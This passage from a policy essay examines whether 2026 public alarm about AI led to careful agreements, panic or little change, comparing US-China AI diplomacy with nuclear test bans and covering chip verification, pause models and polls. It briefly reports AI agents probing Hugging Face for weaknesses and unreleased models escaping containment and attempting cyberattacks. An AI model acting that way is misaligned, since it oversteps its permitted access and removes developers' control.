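All these figures come from closed questions, so they are a poor guide to salience. But attention seems to have risen in September. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, described a surge of public interest after an AI researcher resigned in protest. The resignation post had 172 million views on X within about a week, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Views are a poor measure of how many people were worried, since one person can account for several views and many people scroll past.

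AI was also an issue in the November midterm elections, though often for reasons unrelated to extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that data centers, the large computing sites AI companies depend on, had become a prominent issue in major races. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about AI, told reporters in October that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is believable because a campaigner would like the opposite to be true.

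Voters worried about AI also had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which the Republicans had a small advantage. Seventy-four percent of adults also told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

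Organized protest seems to have been small. Fortune's article on the AP-NORC poll included a photograph of a "small group" holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Larger protests may have happened elsewhere, but they would have needed to be large and sustained to have the kind of effect Knopf found in the 1980s.

### Slowing down alone or with China

Pollsters often ask Americans to choose between caution on AI and staying ahead of China. The results vary with how plainly the pollsters say that caution could mean falling behind.

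*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred developing AI carefully, and 2 in 10 preferred developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could choose the careful approach without believing that the United States would lose anything by it. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more directly about this tradeoff, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if they might give China the lead, according to Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But in the September Politico poll, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, according to Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

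The wording is a more likely explanation, because a voter can imagine strict rules that barely slow a company down. People may instead have become more worried about China between April and September.

Americans can fear both AI and falling behind China. In March 2025 Change Research found that majorities wanted stricter rules at home, wanted to keep the American lead, and wanted to slow China's AI development. Many don't think the United States is ahead. In a June 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might see less to lose from slowing down, or might be more afraid of falling further behind.

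None of these questions was about a slowdown that China would also join. Support for a joint slowdown could be much higher, as support for a nuclear test ban was when the ban also bound the Soviet Union. The closest evidence is from the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which international scientific organizations were among the bodies that people most wanted to decide how advanced AI is developed. That suggests some openness to international control, but not necessarily to inspections of governments, which are very different from scientific advice.

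There is less evidence from other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included Chinese participants, but it did not offer them a joint slowdown either.

Roussel and colleagues used game theory to work out when two rival states would both choose to pause. In their model, the states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically useful work. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible.

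A simplified version with two equally capable states shows how the argument works. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and if both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. The 15 percent risk of catastrophe applies only if the winner raced.

| Payoff to a state | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
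|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better once *C* is at least about 2.3, or a little over twice the value of winning. If the rival races, racing is better however large *C* is. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make two states willing to keep a mutual pause, but not to pause alone. In the full model, which allows for unequal states and uncertainty about who will win, a state that is fearful enough can also choose to pause while its rival races.

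Whether a mutual pause holds also depends on how much a state expects to lose by coming second. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a mutual pause would hold once *C* reached about 1.3. Politicians who describe AI as a race with one winner therefore make a pause harder to justify, even if they don't dispute the danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly see a loss of control as costly. The weak point is the link between public opinion and government action. The players in the model are governments, and a president who dismisses the danger may assign a low cost (*C*) to losing control, whatever voters think. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that states may be unable to verify a moratorium, which could prevent one even if both states wanted it.

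### The warnings of September

Several incidents had already made people uneasy about AI by September. The most notable, according to Mok, was the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed the site for weaknesses two months earlier.

On September 8 Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wondered publicly "if things are moving too fast," according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). A few hours later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers had quit with similar warnings before. This time key staff still at Anthropic publicly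 agreed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had supported the idea, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, had dissented two days earlier.

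Parekh describes a three-step plan the companies proposed, in which they would slow down and the government would make the slowdown binding on everyone. Amodei compared a limit on the speed of AI progress to the US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, according to a commentary by Li Yuhua on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026).

Li thinks commercial interest explains the companies' sudden agreement. By this account, Anthropic wanted its safety methods to become the industry standard, OpenAI needed relief from the cost of expanding, and Elon Musk wanted time for xAI to catch up. Investors in smaller companies worried that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep newcomers out. Americans in the Politico poll were less suspicious. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were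 marketing.

Commercial motives may explain why each company could support a slowdown, but they explain the timing less well, because the companies had faced high costs and stiff competition for years. The resignation, the endorsements it received from staff, and the recent pace of progress explain the timing better. Public alarm probably mattered less at this stage, since the essay came only four days after Coxon's post and most polls of the public's reaction came later. In any case, the companies gave up nothing by supporting a slowdown until one of them actually slowed down.

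Li also warned that the proposal was a trap for China. If China joined, American methods for testing models and monitoring computing power might become international rules that kept China behind. If it refused, the United States could accuse it of rejecting responsibility for AI safety. Li is one commentator, and the Chinese government may not share this view, but it shows that an offer meant to reduce a shared danger can look like an attempt to gain an advantage over a rival.

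### The response in Washington

President Trump opposed a slowdown. He played down the danger and argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). Some commentators agreed, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Parekh wrote on September 14 that neither the US nor the Chinese government had taken up the companies' proposal.

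The president's position was unpopular. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of registered voters thought his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54 percent thought the same of Congress. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

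On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House. Around then he announced that several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. According to 蕃新聞, the principles were voluntary and the agreements set no penalty for breaking them.

Public alarm probably explains why the White House made an announcement five weeks before an election, after the president had spent part of September dismissing the danger. The AI companies' interests explain the announcement's terms better than public alarm does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a standards body of their own, The Express Tribune reported in mid-September. The announcement included no limit on how fast American companies could improve their models because the president, concerned about rivalry with China, did not want one.

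The audits could still matter if auditors publish their findings. But companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments. Anthropic had earlier removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

Members of Congress have introduced stronger measures, including proposals to suspend AI development until the federal government can oversee it. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon, on the right, called for federal action. By early October, Congress had not passed any law regulating AI, and reporters did not expect progress until after the November 3 elections.

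Washington had acted quickly in June. Parekh reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The September warnings came three months later, so they can't explain that decision. But the episode suggests that officials chose to keep the autumn measures mild, since they had recently used much stronger powers against the same companies.

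### Data centers and chips

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of registered voters supported limits on building data centers. Support was 69 percent among Democrats, 55 percent among independents and 43 percent among Republicans. People objected partly because data centers use so much electricity, which can raise bills, and because of their effects on nearby communities.

Fear of AI may add to this opposition, but local costs explain it better. A town that refuses a data center can protect its own electricity supply, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. A local limit could therefore be a sensible response to high bills, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

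Governments have also restricted trade in AI technology, for reasons that have more to do with rivalry. A new US rule on advanced AI chips took effect on November 19, the day the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced their nuclear dialogue. Exporters need a license if the chips are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims.

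The American rule could slow some AI development considerably. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the rule was designed to hold back a rival. It places no limit on American companies, and China has agreed to nothing in return.

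### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

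The delay is the clearest case of a company slowing itself down, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to make little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped.

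Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The decision follows closely from the argument in the September essay, so the worries of people inside the company best explain it. Public alarm may have made the delay easier to defend to investors and employees. Commercial interest could also have contributed, because a company that markets itself on safety benefits from being seen to act on its warnings. But six weeks is a long delay when competitors release new models every few months, and a company interested only in publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it.

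The delay may still be useful despite the small estimate. Six weeks of extra security work may prevent a theft or a failure at Anthropic, even if it doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive. The combined effect could be larger if other companies copied the delay. But the result was discouraging as a test of what one company can do for the whole industry.

### Careful agreement, panic or little change

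Most of the measures taken since September are closest to an outcome in which people are alarmed but policy hardly changes. They fit neither of the other two outcomes, a careful agreement or a panic-driven policy.

| Measure | Best explanation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' call for a slowdown, September | Worry inside the companies, with some commercial interest | A proposal that could lead to a careful agreement |
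| Voluntary safety principles, about September 29 | Public alarm for the timing, commercial interest for the terms | Little change so far |
| Proposals in Congress to suspend AI progress | Alarm about AI | One-sided, and not law by early October |
| Limits on data centers | Electricity costs and local effects | Neither, if the aim is to reduce those costs |
| US chip rule and China's proposed export controls | Rivalry | Neither, because each government acts alone for strategic reasons |
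| Anthropic's training delay, November 30 | Worry inside the company | A careful step by one company, with little effect on the industry |

No measure in the table is a careful agreement. The principles the White House announced come closest, because several companies accepted them together and auditors are supposed to check compliance. But they don't bind the companies, and they don't include the limit on the pace of development that most people worried about AI said they wanted.

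There is also little sign of panic. The safety principles came within three weeks of an alarming event, and such speed is one mark of panic-driven policy, but they placed such light demands on the companies that they could hardly do much damage. A suspension of AI development would be a better example of panic-driven policy if Congress passed one in a hurry. It would bind only American companies, so supporters would need to show that it reduced the danger instead of moving the work abroad. The 20-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was also fast and short-lived, although officials may have had good reasons both to impose it and to lift it.

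Division among the public helps explain the lack of change. People agreed about the danger but not about what to give up to reduce it, and they trusted neither party much more than the other. The president could respond to their alarm by pointing to China. He could also cite the companies' promises as proof that he had acted, without asking Congress for anything.

Three months is a short time to judge the effect of public alarm. Congress could still pass a law, and the White House could add penalties to the principles. The audits will provide an earlier test, because if an auditor finds that a company has broken its promises, the government will have to decide whether to act.

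## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Alarm about AI has changed policy little so far. The nuclear record can help predict how it might affect policy later, but only where AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that mattered for the treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers make the comparison because both technologies have civilian and military uses and could cause a global catastrophe. They also note that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is mostly software, private companies develop it, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful anyway, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson too. That is a good defense of using history to design policies, but predicting how fear will affect governments requires a closer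 match between the two technologies.

### A harm people can see and measure

AI has produced no close equivalent to the strontium-90 that nuclear tests left in children's teeth. The nearest are everyday harms such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills. These are personal and partly measurable, but reducing them would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

Evidence of that larger danger comes mainly from incidents. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their companies' closed environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. These incidents left no trace that a parent could find at home. They show that companies can lose control of a model for a time, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

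Several researchers in Hatz's review stress that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. This may matter less than it seems, because governments failed to agree on controlling the bomb in the months after Hiroshima. Graham's polls also suggest that fear of fallout did little to win Americans over to a test ban. An AI agreement could therefore win broad support without a harm like fallout, but without one it would be harder to find organizers as committed as the families who collected teeth in St. Louis.

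### A remedy narrow enough for both sides

The 1963 treaty let governments keep testing while stopping most fallout. On AI, the United States and China have started with steps that require them to give up even less. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

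Neither step limits how capable AI can become. The channel is closer to what arms controllers call a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness and cooperation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests starting with such measures because countries are still working out their policies on military AI. A hopeful precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban.

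A stronger remedy would cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such caps for a coalition led by the United States and China. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap alone would not pause AI progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

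The 1963 treaty left a similar gap by allowing underground tests, but those tests produced little fallout. A model built with better algorithms could be just as dangerous as one built with more chips, so the draft treaty also restricts some research. With those restrictions it covers the danger better, but governments would find it much harder to accept.

### Checking compliance

In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests that they could detect from a distance. Satellite images can also show a large data center, but not what its chips are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification measures in eight proposed AI agreements and divides verification into three tasks.

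| Task | Proposed methods | If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stop known data centers from breaking the rules | On-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and shutdown as a last resort | Still possible, but more expensive |
| Track new chips | Follow each chip from the factory to an approved data center | Still possible, though secret factories become more practical |
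| Find chips that already exist | Satellites, power and sales records, informants | Becomes impractical first |

Tracking new chips looks most promising, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Finding existing chips is harder. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, located data centers holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but not the other 4.5 million or so. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more.

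Inspectors would also need ways to check what they found. INF Treaty inspectors used a neutron detector to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no equally accepted test for whether an AI system is dangerous. On restricting research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, both of which should help inspectors. But AI will probably automate much of this research, so a secret project would employ fewer people who might reveal it.

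A serious limit on AI would therefore need the kind of intrusive inspections that the Soviet Union refused between 1958 and 1963. In this respect it is more like the proposed comprehensive test ban than the Partial Test Ban Treaty that was eventually signed. Some researchers in Hatz's review argue that focusing on chips could make verification as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. That may be true if governments start counting chips before the stock grows much larger. But counting chips would not stop someone from copying a finished model, a problem with no close nuclear equivalent.

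### Rapid progress

Fast progress can make an agreement harder to keep even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country needs enough time to detect and respond to a secret restart by the other.

Both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months during the pause. In the model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of that research at a given level of AI capability. After 24 months, a cheater would therefore have 16 times the original computing power and could do research four times as fast. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but after 24 months it would need only 5.7. Once that time falls below about 6.9 months, at least one country would be better off with no pause than with a pause and the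 monitoring needed to deter cheating.

| Version of the example | How long both countries can have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 18.9 months |
| Both verifiably do matching safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. But the figures in months depend on values that Gan assumed for illustration. The general point, that growth in computing power shortens the time to respond, is more reliable. It suggests that an agreement limiting new chips as well as training should last longer.

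An AI pause might also need a safeguard that keeps companies ready to restart at short notice, as the Joint Chiefs demanded for nuclear testing in 1963, but that readiness would make it easier for companies to cheat.

### Private developers and commercial benefits

President Eisenhower could halt nuclear tests by ordering his own government to stop. Limits on AI would have to bind private companies, whose executives answer to investors and can lobby against the limits. Amodei has warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety. But the companies might also help. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank, and in September several company leaders asked for a slowdown. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission never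 asked for less testing, although one of its members did.

A test ban also required almost no sacrifice from ordinary people. A long pause in AI could delay medical treatments and economic growth, so support might fall as these delays became clear. Finke therefore recommends that an agreement include a way to loosen its limits, with a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development could safely resume. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. This would not be unusual, since the 1963 treaty required three months' notice.

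### The case that alarm leads to careful agreements

An optimist could argue as follows:

1. Alarm gets leaders to negotiate. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda for their September meeting to concern about catastrophic risks. The objection is that public pressure also helped open talks in 1946, and they failed.
2. Both governments would rather pause together than race. But a country that is behind gives up its chance to catch up, so it has to fear a catastrophe more than the leader does before it will agree.
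3. They can begin with something narrow. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. A narrow deal might also calm the public while development continues, as Boyer thought the test ban did.
4. Inspectors can check the terms by tracking chips. They would have to enter data centers that hold commercial and military secrets, and the two governments distrust each other.
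5. The terms can be fair to both sides. Salib argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and Americans may reject one that lets China catch up.

The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' model show how large the gap in the second step could be. Suppose the race has a single winner, technological uncertainty is low, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The leader would keep a mutual pause even if a catastrophe were only about 0.04 times as bad as winning would be good, but the country behind would keep it only if a catastrophe were at least 3.1 times as bad. American alarm would therefore not be enough to sustain a pause if China is behind and less afraid.

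Washington, though, now seems more reluctant than Beijing. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call does not mean China would accept inspectors, since the Soviet Union also called for bans but would not let others check its compliance.

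Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. This only partly answers the objection about distrust, because each country would still need to know whether the other had applied the brakes. The first and third steps have the best support so far. Verification and fairness are the hardest problems, and public alarm does little to solve either.

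### The case that alarm leads to panic

One reason for pessimism is that a frightened government can act alone. If a serious AI incident made voters demand action, Congress could restrict American companies or tighten controls on China much faster than diplomats could agree on inspections. The alarm of September produced only voluntary promises, but that is weak evidence of what would happen after a disaster, because the alarm followed warnings and attempted cyberattacks, not deaths.

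The pessimist also claims that people who fear AI will come to fear a rival's AI even more, and that this will speed up the race, as talk of a missile gap did around 1960. Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are close, and Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. But fear of losing control of AI should also make winning the race less attractive. And the race began long before September, so alarm cannot have caused it, although alarm might speed it up.

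In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched countries could either both pause or race if a catastrophe would be about 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good, with the other assumptions unchanged. Fear alone would not decide which, because each government's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

Finally, the pessimist has to show that hasty measures would make things worse. Gan gives the example of a rule that slows American companies only once their AI is highly capable, which could let a rival catch up at the most dangerous stage. In the model, this rule lowers the risk from American AI but raises the risk to the world. That result assumes the rival keeps racing, so it supports joint limits more than having no limits.

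Some measures that look like racing could also help bring about an agreement. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten China's progress with trade restrictions to win a mutual slowdown. NATO's missiles gave the Soviet Union a similar reason to bargain in the 1980s. But NATO offered to remove its missiles, while the American chip rule of November 2026 requires nothing in return.

### The Montreal Protocol

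The ozone treaty is the best precedent for the optimist. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but did not commit to cutting CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole.

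Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out these chemicals entirely. Gan notes that nearly every country eventually took part.

The discovery of the ozone hole increased public alarm, but negotiators were already at work. Governments had debated the problem for years, and an international scientific assessment gave them a common set of facts. Experts had not yet settled what caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but they agreed enough about the long-term danger to justify a first cut in ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol also provided for regular scientific reviews that could lead to deeper cuts.

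CFCs were also much easier to give up than frontier AI would be. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits before the Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage. Measuring the atmosphere can also help reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The protocol is therefore a useful example of how preparation can turn alarm into an agreement, but it is weak evidence about whether rivals would accept one on AI.

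### The Patriot Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. A House committee had unanimously approved a more limited bill, but House leaders replaced it shortly before the vote. The Senate passed the final act by 98 votes to 1. Congress chose these remedies before it knew what had gone wrong, since it did not create the commission that investigated the attacks until more than a year later.

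Preparation mattered here too, but officials had done most of it. They already wanted many of the new powers, and the attacks removed most of the resistance. Critics had little time to respond, and legislators heard little independent expert advice about which powers would prevent another attack.

Some of the changes were useful, such as making it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, but others were poorly suited to the danger. From 2006 the government used one section of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the program in 2015.

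Congress had set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 as a safeguard against haste, but it later made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to reconsider a law but doesn't ensure that they will.

After a shock, governments are likely to adopt whatever proposals are ready. Export controls already exist and are easy to tighten, while a verification system for AI has mostly yet to be built. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare one. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes research modeled on Project Vela, the American program to improve the detection of nuclear tests, and on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Such research would be useful even if the public never panicked, because inspectors need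 tested methods.

### Signs to watch

| What to watch | Sign of movement toward a careful agreement | Sign of panic or a faster race |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on AI | Technical experts from both countries test ways to check data centers | Officials exchange accusations or stop meeting |
| Incident channel | A government reports a failure of its own | Governments use it only to blame each other, or not at all |
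| Chip controls | A government offers to relax them in return for limits it can check | Each side tightens them after the other's advances and offers nothing |
| New laws | Legislators hear independent experts and require a review of results | A bill passes within days of an incident, with no plan to measure its effect |
| AI companies | They accept binding rules and let auditors publish their findings | They cite China to escape rules, or cut safety tests to release models sooner |
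| Public opinion | People support a joint slowdown even when pollsters mention inspectors and costs | Greater worry about AI goes with greater support for beating China |

The US-China incident channel could provide some of the earliest evidence of cooperation. The United States had proposed notification of AI incidents that threaten national security, but mistrust and competition made it hard to arrange, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Reporting a failure would require a government to admit a weakness to its main rival, so a voluntary report from either one would be better evidence of cooperation than another joint statement.
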